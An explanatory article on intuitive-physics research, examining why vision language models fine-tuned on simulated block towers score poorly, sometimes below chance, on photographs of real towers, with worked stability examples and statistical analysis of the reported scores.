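# Why physical reasoning learned from synthetic scenes fails on photographs

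## What does it take to judge whether a tower will fall?

Intuitive physics is the ability to predict what objects will do without explicit calculation. People rely on it constantly. *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013) gives the examples of seeing at a glance that a stack of dishes will topple or that a branch will bear a child's weight. Even three-month-old infants have an implicit sense that an unsupported object should fall, according to *Object geometry serves humans’ intuitive physics of stability*.

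Vision models, which are programs that take images as input, can learn to make such predictions from simulated scenes. Simulated pictures are easy to produce, and the computer that draws them also calculates what happens next. Some of these models do well on new simulated scenes but badly on photographs of the same situation. In *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), models trained on simulated block towers scored below chance on photographs of real ones for some tower sizes.

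Block towers are the standard test in this field. The usual task is a stability judgment, a yes-or-no answer to whether a pictured stack will stay up. Uddenberg, Kwak and Scholl (2026), in *Reconstructing mental representations of block towers*, note that nearly all the work they cite on physical stability, from psychology, neuroscience and AI, asks people directly, for instance, "Will this tower fall?" Battaglia and colleagues did much to establish this format by showing people pictures of towers and asking for a prediction. According to Smith, Hamrick and colleagues in *Intuitive physics as probabilistic inference*, a model that runs several rough simulations, each with the blocks in slightly different places, fitted people's answers better than rules of thumb such as the height of the tower did.

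The question is appealing partly because anyone can understand it, yet the answer depends on real mechanics. A computer can also work out the correct answer. Smith and colleagues contrast this with social reasoning, where it is hard or impossible to say what the right prediction would have been. Towers are easy to build, too. In *Learning Physical Intuition of Block Towers by Example*, Lerer, Gross and Fergus (2016) gave this as one of their reasons for choosing blocks, since it let them test on real towers what a network had learned from simulated ones.

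### The stability rule

A stack of blocks stands if and only if, at every contact between two blocks, the centre of mass of all the blocks above lies over the contact area. The centre of mass is the average position of the mass, and the contact area is the patch where the two blocks touch. *ShapeStacks* (Groth, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018), which presents a dataset of about 20,000 simulated stacks, states this rule as a lemma. The rule covers towers at rest on flat ground, with one object per level, made of rigid objects without dents or hollows in their outline.

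To apply it, number the blocks from 1 at the bottom to n at the top, with masses m and horizontal positions x. The part of the tower above block k has its centre of mass at

Xₖ = (mₖ₊₁xₖ₊₁ + … + mₙxₙ) / (mₖ₊₁ + … + mₙ)

For equal blocks this is the plain average of their positions. The tower is stable if, for every k from 1 to n − 1, the point Xₖ lies over the area where block k touches block k + 1. (The bottom block also has to rest on the ground, but its whole underside does so, and for the towers below that contact never decides the matter.)

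Three equal cubes of width 1 are stacked with their centres at 0, 0.35 and 0.75 along one horizontal direction. The second cube is offset from the first by 0.35, and the third from the second by 0.40. Both offsets are less than half a width, so each cube, considered alone, would balance on the one below. But the upper two together have their centre of mass at (0.35 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.55, which is beyond the bottom cube's edge at 0.5, so they tip over that edge and the tower falls.

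The opposite can happen too. If the cubes are at 0, 0.6 and 0.2, the second would fall off the first on its own, because its centre lies beyond the edge. The third cube moves the joint centre of the upper two back to 0.4, so the tower stands. Groth and colleagues call this counterbalancing, and note that such a stack can't be built one block at a time.

| Cube centres | Contact | Contact area runs from | Centre of mass above | Holds? |
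|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.35, 0.75 | second and third cube | 0.25 to 0.85 | 0.75 | yes |
| 0, 0.35, 0.75 | first and second cube | −0.15 to 0.5 | 0.55 | no |
| 0, 0.6, 0.2 | second and third cube | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.2 | yes |
| 0, 0.6, 0.2 | first and second cube | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.4 | yes |

So a viewer who only compares each block with the one below it can wrongly predict either that a tower will fall or that it will stand. The comparison is enough for two blocks, which have only one contact, but it can fail with three or more. Children have to learn something similar. *The Impact of a Construction Play on 5- to 6-Year-Old Children’s Reasoning* describes how, as they get older, children begin to consider how weight is distributed, which is necessary for asymmetrical objects but not for symmetrical ones. The upper two cubes in the first example together form an asymmetrical object.

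The towers in Uddenberg and colleagues' experiments give a rough idea of how often people would be wrong if they checked only neighbouring blocks. The researchers' program added blocks one at a time, so that each would have stayed on its immediate support if nothing else had been there. When the researchers simulated gravity, 32 of 200 four-block towers and 56 of 200 six-block towers were unstable. Someone checking only neighbours would have called every tower stable and been right for 84% of the four-block towers and 72% of the six-block ones. These blocks were oblong, and the figures for cubes would differ. A cue like this is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the right answer in the data at hand but is not what makes the answer right.

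The rule also needs coordinates, which a picture does not supply. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues point out that a model has to tell the blocks apart and judge distances and volumes from a flat image, and also know something about gravity, mass and friction. A wrong answer can come from misreading the image or misunderstanding the physics. The first example above fails by 0.05 of a block width, which is two pixels in an image where a cube is 40 pixels wide.

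People also find this hard. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Approximate Probabilistic Simulation and Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2016), people judged simulated four-block towers and were right about 93% of the unstable ones but only 38% of the stable ones. A carefully balanced tower looks as if it is about to fall. On the simulated towers of Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, people averaged 62% accuracy with two blocks, 71% with three and 68% with four. "Human-level" performance on this task is therefore a fairly modest standard.

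### How a simulator labels its own pictures

Training a model takes thousands of pictures with known outcomes. In *Learning Manipulation under Physics Constraints with Visual Perception*, Li, Leonardis and colleagues (2019) used simulation because collecting real data is expensive and no large, clean collection existed to learn physics from. Simulations like these run on a physics engine, a program like those used in video games, which computes step by step how objects move under gravity and contact forces. A synthetic scene is an image or video rendered from such a simulation, whose outcome the engine has computed.

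Li and colleagues' procedure is typical. A program generates a random tower within set limits, such as the number and size of the blocks, and stores each block's position. It renders a picture of the tower, then runs the physics engine and records whether the tower stood. The model is trained on the picture and the recorded outcome, known as the label, and never sees the stored positions.

Judging whether a tower will fall requires a definition of falling. Uddenberg and colleagues simulated ten seconds and called a tower unstable if any block had moved more than half the length of a block's short side. Zhang and colleagues derived their labels from the coordinates with the stability rule, without a physics engine. Groth and colleagues used both methods and discarded every stack on which the two disagreed, since a simulator is not perfectly precise. Labels from an engine alone may therefore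 contain a few errors, presumably among the towers closest to tipping.

A set of towers should also be split about evenly between stable and unstable, so that chance, the accuracy expected from guessing, is 50%. Zhang and colleagues report that stacking their four blocks uniformly at random makes about 75% of towers unstable, so a model that predicted a fall for every picture would score about 75%. They therefore drew each block's displacement from a bell curve centred on the block below, with a standard deviation of 0.29 block widths, which made half the towers stable and half unstable. Cubeworld, the set of simulated block scenes that Schulze Buschoff and colleagues made for their study, also balances the outcomes, by reducing the permitted displacements as towers grow so that stable and unstable towers are roughly even at every height.

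Some simulated datasets vary much more in appearance than others. Lerer and colleagues ran 180,000 simulations and randomised the position and orientation of the blocks, the camera position, the background textures and the lighting, hoping that what a network learned would transfer more easily. Groth and colleagues rendered each stack from 16 camera angles, also with random textures and lights. Cubeworld towers vary in colour, size, rotation and displacement, but all stand in a bare grey room.

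### What the models are, and what their scores measure

The models of 2016 were convolutional networks, neural networks that scan an image for learned local patterns. Given a picture of a tower, they output a number for how likely it is to fall. Much of the recent work instead uses vision language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides these models into three parts: a visual encoder, which turns the image into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers); a language model, which handles the text and does most of the "reasoning"; and a mechanism that lets the language model use the image vectors as it answers.

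Schulze Buschoff and colleagues showed such a model a picture and asked whether the tower would fall, with "Yes" for an unstable tower and "No" for a stable one. They then compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two words and took the more probable word as its judgment. This method cannot record "I can't tell" as an answer.

Before fine-tuning, these models performed at around chance. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a narrower task. Here, the model receives many pictures of towers with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make those answers more probable. Researchers hope that a general model can already recognize blocks, edges and shadows, and only has to learn the physics.

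One can then test the trained model on new examples from the same source as its training data, such as fresh Cubeworld towers of the same heights. The share it answers correctly is its in-distribution accuracy. This test guards against plain memorising, but a model can also pass it by using a shortcut that works throughout the simulated set. A harder test involves a distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the test data, such as taller towers or photographs.

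*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes covariate shift from what it calls semantic or concept shift. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the relationship between inputs and correct answers, P(Y|X), stays the same. In a semantic or concept shift, that relationship changes. Going from simulated towers to real ones is mostly a covariate shift, because the centre-of-mass rule applies to both painted wooden blocks and blocks in a game engine. But the relationship can also change, because real cubes have uneven faces and different friction, so a real tower near its tipping point may fall when the simulated version would stand.

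A naturalistic scene is a photograph or video of real objects, or an image made to resemble one closely. One set of such images has been the common test for block towers for a decade.

### The real-tower photographs

Lerer and colleagues made the set for their 2016 paper. They stacked four wooden cubes, spray-painted red, green, blue and yellow, by hand into towers two, three or four high in front of a white bedsheet. A camera on a tripod filmed each tower at 60 frames per second, so the "photographs" are stills from short films. The test image is the still from before any movement.

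An unstable tower would fall before the camera could record it, so the researchers held a white pole against the top block and then whipped it upwards. Towers that could not stand by themselves collapsed. The researchers used the pole on stable towers too, because otherwise a model could have learned to predict a collapse from the pole. They report that the blocks moved noticeably only once the pole was several inches clear, so the pole itself probably knocked over few towers.

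The resulting set has 493 examples, with 115 towers of two blocks, 139 of three and 239 of four. Four-block towers make up nearly half the set, so they count most in any overall score. Stable and unstable towers are balanced across the whole set, which puts chance at 50%, but Lerer and colleagues don't report the balance at each height. They did not try to match the physical properties of the wooden cubes to those of their simulated ones, and they acknowledge that imperfections in the cubes added some randomness to which towers stood. Even applying the rule perfectly to the visible positions of the blocks might therefore misjudge a few towers.

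Their own networks did much better than chance on these images, but much worse than in simulation. Researchers still use the set. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues tested on 100 of the images, and *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (2026) again pairs simulated towers of two to four cubes with the same photographs.

The real photographs are much simpler than a cluttered kitchen shelf. Each shows one stack, built from the same four cubes, in front of the same kind of plain backdrop, with nothing else in view that could hold a block up or push it over. Pramod, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant representation of physical stability in the human brain*, objected that researchers had tested convolutional networks only in "very narrow domains" such as coloured block towers, and instead assembled photographs of objects and people in safe and precarious positions.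 By that standard, the step from Cubeworld to the bedsheet is small, because the number of blocks, their shape and the question all stay the same. A model that succeeds on these photographs may still fail on the kitchen shelf, and any failure here is on about the easiest real scenes anyone could have set up.

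## What happened when models trained on simulated towers were shown photographs?

Fine-tuning on simulated towers made vision language models much better at judging new simulated towers, but it helped little with photographs of real ones. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues first posted these results in February 2025 and presented a revised version, *Testing the Limits of Fine-Tuning for Improving Visual Cognition*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July.

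The researchers wanted to know whether a model that learns to judge stacks of blocks in one setting can do so in another. They tested the trained models on new scenes like those in the training set, on stacks of other heights, on photographs, and on a different question about stacks that looked like the training ones.

### Towers and pyramids

Besides towers of two to seven cubes, Cubeworld contains pyramids, in which each row has one cube fewer than the row below. The pyramids have two to five rows, for a total of 3, 6, 10 or 15 cubes. One cube, never the top one, is red, and the question is whether any other cube would fall if the red one were not there.

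The researchers call the pyramid task causal reasoning because the answer depends on a situation that the picture does not show. The physics is the same as for a tower, though, because removing the red cube from the bottom of the smallest pyramid leaves one cube above another. For example, the two bottom cubes might have width 1 and be centred at 0 and 1.1, with the top cube centred at 0.7. The right-hand cube extends from 0.6 to 1.6, so the top cube's centre lies over it, and the top cube would stay up without the left-hand one. The left-hand cube extends only to 0.5, so the top cube would fall without the right-hand one.

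A model that has learned to answer the pyramid question should therefore be able to judge at least the simplest towers. The researchers made the two kinds of scenes look alike so that differences in appearance would not prevent this.

### How the training worked

The team used two sizes of Qwen2-VL, a vision language model from Alibaba, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). Qwen2-VL had already trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens (small pieces of text or image) of image-related data, so it had presumably processed many photographs before it processed any Cubeworld towers.

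Adjusting billions of parameters is expensive, and it can also damage what a model already knows. The researchers instead froze the original parameters and added low-rank adapters, which are small sets of new parameters that modify what each layer of the model does. A layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers x, by a large table of numbers, W. With an adapter, the output becomes

Wx + L₁L₂x

where L₂ condenses the input into a short list of r numbers and L₁ expands that list back to full length. Training changes only L₁ and L₂. The researchers set r to 16. If W had 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it would contain 16 million numbers, while L₁ and L₂ together would contain 128,000, or 0.8% as many. To save memory, the team also stored the frozen parameters at reduced precision, using 4 bits for each.

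The adapters went into both the visual encoder and the language model, so training could change how the model processed the image as well as how it turned the result into an answer.

Each model trained for ten passes (epochs) over 10,000 pictures with their correct answers. Some models trained on towers of two to four blocks and others on towers of five to seven. For pyramids, some trained on the two smaller sizes and others on the two larger ones. The team ran each training setup with three random seeds, which changed the adapters' starting values and the selection of training pictures, and averaged the results.

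The researchers treated whichever word, "Yes" or "No", had the higher probability as the model's judgment. They first rescaled the two probabilities with the softmax function so that they added up to 1. For example, probabilities of 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.1 for "No" become 0.69 and 0.31. The rescaling doesn't affect accuracy because it never changes which word has the higher probability.

This method could mislead if a model would have answered differently in free text, so the researchers also collected free-text answers. Those answers agreed with the probabilities.

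### Results on simulated scenes

Fine-tuning on towers of two to four blocks raised the accuracy of both the 2-billion-parameter and the 7-billion-parameter model from around chance to between 68% and 83% on new towers of those sizes.

That is better than people did on the same 120 simulated towers, half of them stable, with 20 of each height. The 100 participants averaged 63% overall, with 67% on towers of two to four blocks and 60% on those of five to seven. They received a small bonus for each correct answer.

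Training on short towers also improved accuracy on taller ones. Accuracy fell as blocks were added, but even at seven blocks it stayed above the untrained model's. So the models had learned something that applied beyond the heights in their training set, at least when the towers came from the same simulator.

Training on tall towers worked less well. The 2-billion model barely improved. The 7-billion model improved by about the same amount at every height, but on towers of five to seven blocks it did no better than the model that had trained only on short ones. The researchers suggest that tall towers are harder to learn from because they are harder to judge, as the human scores also indicate. Cubeworld's design probably contributes, because its taller towers have smaller displacements, so judging whether they will fall depends on finer detail in the image.

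Pyramids were easier, and people averaged 72% on them. The 7-billion-parameter models improved at every pyramid size, whichever pyramids they had trained on. Across both tasks, they scored between 61% and 91% on the sizes they had trained on.

Yet models trained on pyramids did not learn to judge towers, and training on towers did not teach models to answer the pyramid question. The look of the scenes did not change, so unfamiliar images cannot be the whole reason these models fail outside their training. If a model had learned the stability rule in a form it could reuse, training on pyramids should have helped with at least the two-block towers.

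The failure in the other direction is weaker evidence. Every pyramid in the pictures is standing, and the removal of a cube is described only in the question. A model that had learned to judge the pictured stack, and made little use of the wording, would tend to answer "No" to every question. It would score about 50% even if it judged every pictured stack correctly.

### Results on photographs

The 7-billion-parameter model trained on simulated towers of two to four blocks was tested on 100 photographs of real towers of the same heights. It beat chance only on towers of four blocks. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues show the score for each height only in charts and don't name the heights at which accuracy fell below 50%. For this model, they must have been two blocks, three blocks or both.

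This is an odd pattern. Comparing neighbouring blocks is enough for a two-block tower but not for a four-block one, so if the physics were the obstacle, one would expect the model to fail on the four-block towers first. (Fewer blocks don't always make an easier picture, however. People did slightly worse on two-block simulated towers than on those with three or four.)

The number of photographs is also small. If the 100 images had the same mix of heights as the full set, about 23 showed two blocks, 28 showed three and 49 showed four. Each photograph of a two-block tower would then change the score for two-block towers by more than four percentage points, so a score slightly below 50% could easily be due to chance.

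An overall score could hide the problem, because four-block towers make up about half the set. A hypothetical model that scored 45% on two- and three-block towers and 65% on four-block towers would have an overall accuracy of about 55%, which looks like modest success. *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* reports only an overall score for these photographs, about 60% for a newer model after similar training, so that score could hide the same problem.

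People's scores show that the photographs are not simply harder than the simulated towers. In *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2025) had already collected 107 participants' judgments of 100 randomly chosen photographs, because Lerer and colleagues' original human experiment was small. The participants were right 65.6% of the time.

| Towers | Average human accuracy |
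|---|---|
| Simulated, two blocks | 62% |
| Simulated, three blocks | 71% |
| Simulated, four blocks | 68% |
| Simulated, five blocks | 65% |
| Simulated, six blocks | 58% |
| Simulated, seven blocks | 56% |
| Photographs, two to four blocks | 65.6% |

People scored about the same on photographs as on simulated towers of the same heights, although different people took the two tests. The trained model did better than people in simulation, but it lost most or all of its advantage over guessing on photographs of the smaller real towers. The comparison is a little unfair to the model because people learn about blocks from real objects and are less familiar with computer drawings of towers, though that unfamiliarity barely lowered their scores.

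### Training on towers and pyramids together

The researchers also trained models on 5,000 towers and 5,000 pyramids together. These joint models did well on both tasks, only slightly worse than models trained on one task alone. A 7-billion-parameter model with small adapters can therefore learn both, so a lack of capacity does not explain why learning from one task failed to carry over to the other.

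The joint models also did somewhat better on the photographs. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues conclude that diverse training data helps a model to generalise, and their revised abstract fits this conclusion. In February they wrote that fine-tuning does not produce robust, human-like generalisation, but in the published version they limit the claim to "task-specific fine-tuning". The plain-language summary for the conference is less careful. Its claim is that models can't transfer what they have learned to other related tasks, which leaves out both the improvement on taller towers and the joint models' results.

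The improvement was uneven, however, and no joint model did well on photographs of towers of every height. The researchers noticed an apparent trade-off, in which models that did well on simulated towers of two to four blocks did poorly on photographs of two- and three-block towers. The joint model they rated best overall was trained on towers of five to seven blocks and on the smaller pyramids, so its training included no tower as short as those in the photographs.

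This trade-off is hard to explain if training teaches models the physics of towers, because better knowledge of when a two-block tower falls should help with any two-block tower, simulated or real. It would make more sense if the models learned something specific to short Cubeworld towers, such as a shortcut based on how the pictures look, and the models that relied on it most did worse on photographs as a result. The pattern comes from a handful of models, though, so it is only a reason to suspect a shortcut.

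It is also unclear whether diversity caused the improvement. The joint models trained on half as many towers as the others, because the total stayed at 10,000 pictures. The pyramids may have taught them something useful about support, or the models may have done better on photographs just because they had less opportunity to specialise in simulated towers. Training a model on only 5,000 towers would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers don't report such a test.

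### Training on people's answers

In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the correct training labels with human judgments. About 100 people judged roughly 100 simulated towers each, so that each of the 10,000 training pictures of two- to four-block towers had one person's answer. These answers matched the true outcome only 63.5% of the time.

The model trained on people's judgments still learned to predict whether towers would really fall. On simulated towers, it was only slightly less accurate than the model trained on the true outcomes. It also worked on taller towers, as that model did, though accuracy fell as height increased. When different people make different mistakes about similar towers, many of the mistakes cancel out over thousands of examples, which makes it easier to learn what their judgments have in common.

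On the photographs, the model trained on human answers did better than the one trained on true outcomes. It was more accurate, and it also agreed more with people. To measure agreement, the researchers used Cohen's kappa (κ), which is intended to exclude the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 1 means that two judges always give the same answer, and 0 means that they agree no more often than expected from their accuracy alone. On a yes-or-no question, two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the pictures. If they actually agree on 65%, κ is (0.65 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.17.

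The researchers compared the models with each participant separately and averaged the results:

| What the 7-billion model trained on | κ with people on simulated towers | κ with people on photographs | κ with people on pyramids |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outcomes, towers of 2–4 blocks | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| People's answers, towers of 2–4 blocks | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| True outcomes, pyramids of 3 and 6 blocks | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.42 |

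The model trained on human answers agreed with people about twice as well as the model trained on true outcomes on simulated towers (0.35 against 0.17), and about three times as well on photographs (0.31 against 0.10). Its agreement also hardly fell between simulations and photographs, while the other model's fell substantially. Training on human answers helped the model cope with a new appearance but not with a new question, since neither model agreed with people about pyramids.

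The formula above always gives a κ of zero when one of the judges is the answer key, because the expected and observed agreement both equal the other judge's accuracy. But Schulze Buschoff and colleagues report high κ values between a model and the correct answers. At least for those values, they must have calculated the expected agreement differently, most likely in the usual way, from how often each judge says "Yes". With that method, two judges can have a κ well above zero just because both are often right.

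If they used the usual version of κ for the comparisons with people too, the 0.17 may reflect little more than shared correct answers. The 0.35 for the model trained on human answers would still be informative, because on a balanced set a person who is right 63% of the time has a κ of only 0.26 with the answer key. The model could agree with people more than the answer key did only if it made some of the same mistakes.

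People's flawed judgments carry over to photographs better than correct labels do, possibly because those judgments come from experience with real objects. A model that imitates them may learn to use features that simulated and real towers share, such as a visible lean, which makes a tower look precarious in both. The true outcomes in Cubeworld can depend on differences of a pixel or two, and a model that learns to detect these may be learning details of how one simulator draws cubes.

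The errors in the human labels may also have helped, by making it harder for the model to fit such details closely. One could check this by training a model on the true outcomes with 36.5% of them flipped at random, so that the labels were as inaccurate as the human ones but involved no human judgment. If that model did equally well on the photographs, noise would be the explanation. If it did worse, something about the particular mistakes people make when judging towers would be useful for training.

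## What does a score below chance mean?

A score well below chance may mean that a model has learned something false about towers, so that reversing its answers would improve its score. This can happen if a cue from the simulator points to the opposite outcome in photographs. The score may also be low because the test includes too few pictures, because the model favours one answer on a set where the other is more often correct, or because the scoring program can't read the model's answers.

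### Too few photographs

About 23 of the 100 photographs that Schulze Buschoff and colleagues used probably showed two-block towers. Suppose a model judges 9 of those 23 correctly, or 39%. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for its accuracy on a much larger set of similar photographs:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of correct answers, n is the number of pictures, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.391 and n = 23, the interval runs from 22% to 59%, which includes 50% and almost reaches the 62% that people average on simulated two-block towers.

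Someone tossing a coin for each of the 23 towers would score this low, with 9 or fewer right, about 20% of the time. By a common convention, a result counts as more than noise only if guessing would produce a score at least as far from 50%, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. The table shows how low a score must be to pass that test.

| Photographs | Number | Correct answers, at most | Accuracy, at most |
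|---|---|---|---|
| Two blocks, in a sample of 100 | 23 | 6 | 26% |
| Three blocks, in a sample of 100 | 28 | 8 | 29% |
| Four blocks, in a sample of 100 | 49 | 17 | 35% |
| Whole sample | 100 | 39 | 39% |
| Two blocks, in the full set of 493 | 115 | 46 | 40% |

A score of 39% on 23 towers is therefore weak evidence of anything, but the same score on all 115 two-block towers would be hard to explain by chance.

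It also matters how many scores there are. The heat map in which Schulze Buschoff and colleagues present their main results covers eight trained models and three heights of real tower, so it contains 24 scores on photographs. If all eight models were guessing, about half of those scores would be below 50%. There would also be more than a one-in-three chance that at least one was low enough to pass the test in the table. (This assumes that the scores are independent, which is not quite true because all the models judged the same photographs.)

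Averaging over three training runs reduces the effect of randomness in training, but it can't make up for a small set of photographs. If several of the 23 towers mislead this kind of model, all three runs will probably get them wrong, so the runs don't count as 69 independent tests.

Even scores from all 493 photographs are noisy, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points according to Lerer and colleagues. The simplest model they trained on simulated towers, which applied a formula directly to the pixels, scored 49.3% on the real ones. That is only 0.7 points below chance, too small a gap to show that the model does worse than guessing.

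### A preference for one answer

A model that says "stable" 90% of the time, whatever it sees, will do badly on a set where few towers are stable. If 30% of them are, it will be right on 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 34%. More generally, if s is the share of towers that are stable and q is the share of "stable" answers, a model whose answers have nothing to do with the towers has an expected accuracy of

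sq + (1 − s)(1 − q) = ½ + 2(s − ½)(q − ½)

On a balanced set, s is ½ and the last term disappears. The expected accuracy is then exactly 50%, however strongly the model leans towards one answer.

The full set of photographs is balanced, but the two-block towers within it may not be, and Schulze Buschoff and colleagues don't give the split for their 100. Even if the two-block towers in the full set were evenly split, a random draw of 23 would include eight or fewer of one kind about one time in six. A model that always gave the rarer answer would then score 35% or less.

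A model is quite likely to become biased toward one answer when it moves from simulation to photographs. Lerer and colleagues noticed that one of their networks overestimated the stability of real towers, probably because the real blocks had different physical properties from the simulated ones.

A bias toward one answer can also hide real skill. Suppose a model correctly labels 95% of stable towers but only 20% of unstable ones. On a set where 30% are stable, it scores 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 42.5%. Yet its answers are informative, because it labels towers that fall "unstable" four times as often as towers that stand.

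### A cue that has reversed

If a model relies on a cue that no longer predicts the answer in photographs, it will be guessing and score about 50%. The score falls below that if the cue usually points to the wrong answer. Suppose a model follows the cue in 80% of cases, and in photographs the cue is right only 20% of the time. If the model is 70% accurate in the remaining cases, it scores 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 30%. Balancing the set would not raise this score, and testing on more photographs would only estimate it more precisely.

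It is hard to think of a cue that would reverse in this way for two-block towers. The offset between the blocks determines whether such a tower falls, and a large offset indicates a fall in both photographs and simulations. The reversed cue would have to be something else about the picture, such as the shading or the tower's position in the frame.

The wording of the question can have the same effect. "Yes" means that the tower will fall in the 2025 study, but that it is stable in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* If a model trained on one question ignored the new wording when asked the other, each answer would mean the opposite of what it meant in training, and 70% accuracy would become 30%. Neither study mixes the two versions, but anyone who tests a trained model with a new question could easily do so.

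### Answers that can't be read

A model trained on a different task may reply to a yes-or-no question with a number. If researchers count such replies as wrong, accuracy can fall below 50% even when most of the valid answers are correct. For example, if 40% of replies are invalid and 60% of the rest are correct, the score is 36%.

Leaving out the invalid replies can inflate the score, because a model may answer properly more often on the easier pictures. It is best to report the number of invalid replies along with both scores.

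This problem can't explain the below-chance scores in the 2025 study, because comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" always produces a judgment.

### Telling the causes apart

Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on stable towers and its accuracy on unstable towers. The model that predicts "stable" 90% of the time regardless of the tower gets 90% of the stable towers right and 10% of the unstable ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50% whatever the proportion of stable towers. If a reversed cue misleads a model equally often on both kinds of tower, balanced accuracy is as low as ordinary accuracy.

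Balanced accuracy still depends on the threshold for classifying a tower as unstable. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve avoids this by using the model's predicted probability that each tower will fall. One lowers the threshold for predicting a fall step by step, and at each step plots the share of unstable towers correctly classified against the share of stable towers wrongly classified as unstable. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen unstable tower gets a higher fall probability than a randomly chosen stable one, with ties counting as half. An area of 0.5 means that the probabilities rank the towers no better than chance, and an area well below 0.5 means that stable towers tend to get higher fall probabilities than unstable ones.

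For example, a model might give three unstable towers fall probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.20, and two stable towers 0.30 and 0.10. All five are below 0.5, so the model classifies every tower as stable. Its accuracy is 40% and its balanced accuracy is 50%. But the unstable tower has the higher probability in five of the six possible pairs of an unstable and a stable tower, so the area under the ROC curve is 0.83. The model separates unstable towers from stable ones quite well, and only its threshold needs to be lower.

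| Cause of the low score | Balanced accuracy | Area under the ROC curve | Best check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | near 50%, on either side | near 0.5, on either side | test on more photographs |
| Lean towards one answer | about 50%, or higher if the model has some skill | 0.5 or higher | count the answers of each kind |
| Reversed cue | below 50% | below 0.5 | alter the suspected cue and test again |
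| Invalid answers counted as wrong | can be below 50% | unaffected, if it uses the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" | count the invalid answers |

Both measures are also noisy. On a small, uneven subset, balanced accuracy can be noisier than ordinary accuracy, because half of the score may depend on seven or eight towers.

### GPT-4o-mini's 36.8%

In *Physics Context Builders* (2025), Balazadeh, Ataei and colleagues tested several models on simulated stacks and on photographs of 20 real stacks of 3D-printed objects. GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored 36.8% when asked whether the real stacks were stable. It had not been trained on the simulated stacks, so its score can't show whether such training carries over to photographs.

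The percentage corresponds to 7 correct answers out of 19, so one answer is presumably missing. Guessing would produce 7 or fewer correct answers about 18% of the time, and the Wilson interval runs from 19% to 59%, so the score is compatible with noise.

The F1 score that Balazadeh and colleagues report in the same table suggests that GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer for all 19 stacks. For each answer, F1 is twice the number of times the model gave it correctly, divided by the number of times the model gave it plus the number of times it was the right answer. If the model always gave one answer and was right on 7 stacks, F1 is 2 × 7 / (19 + 7) = 0.538 for that answer and zero for the other. Averaging the two in proportion to how often each is the right answer, which is a usual method, gives 7/19 × 0.538 = 0.198. This matches the reported F1 of 19.8 on a scale of 100.

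So GPT-4o-mini probably gave one answer every time, and it was the rarer correct answer. The same arithmetic gives likely counts for other models on these photographs:

| Model | Accuracy on real stacks | Right where the rarer answer was correct | Right where the commoner answer was correct | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 7 of 7 | 0 of 12 | 50% |
| GPT-4o-mini with a simulation-trained helper | 40.0% | 6 of 7 | 2 of 13 | 51% |
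| PaliGemma before fine-tuning | 65.0% | 0 of 7 | 13 of 13 | 50% |
| PaliGemma after fine-tuning on simulated stacks | 65.0% | 7 of 7 | 6 of 13 | 73% |

These counts are inferences. The method reproduces only six of the eight F1 scores that Balazadeh and colleagues report for this question, so their scoring may differ from it in some detail.

The second row is another below-chance result after synthetic training. The helper is a small model, trained on simulated stacks, that describes the picture in words for GPT-4o-mini. With its help, GPT-4o-mini judged 84.7% of the simulated stacks correctly but only 40% of the real ones. If the counts are right, it gave the rarer answer for 17 of the 20 real stacks, and this bias explains the whole shortfall. The result resembles the pattern in the 2025 study, but there is no sign of a reversed cue.

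Plain accuracy can also mislead in the other direction, by making it look as if training had no effect. PaliGemma, a small vision language model from Google, scored 65% on the photographs both before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, it seems to have given the more common answer every time. Afterwards, it gave the rarer answer for all seven stacks where that was correct and for seven of the other 13. If those 14 answers had been unrelated to the stacks, they would have included all seven only about 4% of the time. This is modest evidence that the training carried over to the photographs.

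Before fine-tuning, PaliGemma scored 39.1% on the simulated stacks. That test set was much larger, so noise can't plausibly explain a score below chance. Training the model only to describe the scenes raised its accuracy at naming the object above or below another from 8.5% to 100%, but its stability score stayed at exactly 39.1%, as would be expected if it always gave the same answer. PaliGemma was therefore very probably not judging stability in simulation, where it scored below chance, or on photographs, where it scored well above chance.

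### A score of 31% on 100 photographs

*Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (2026) reports a much lower score for its sample size. One of its models scored 0.31 on 100 of the real-tower photographs. Guessing would produce 31 or fewer correct answers about once in 11,000 tries. The main comparison gives scores on these photographs for eight models, and even among eight, a score this low would be very unlikely by luck.

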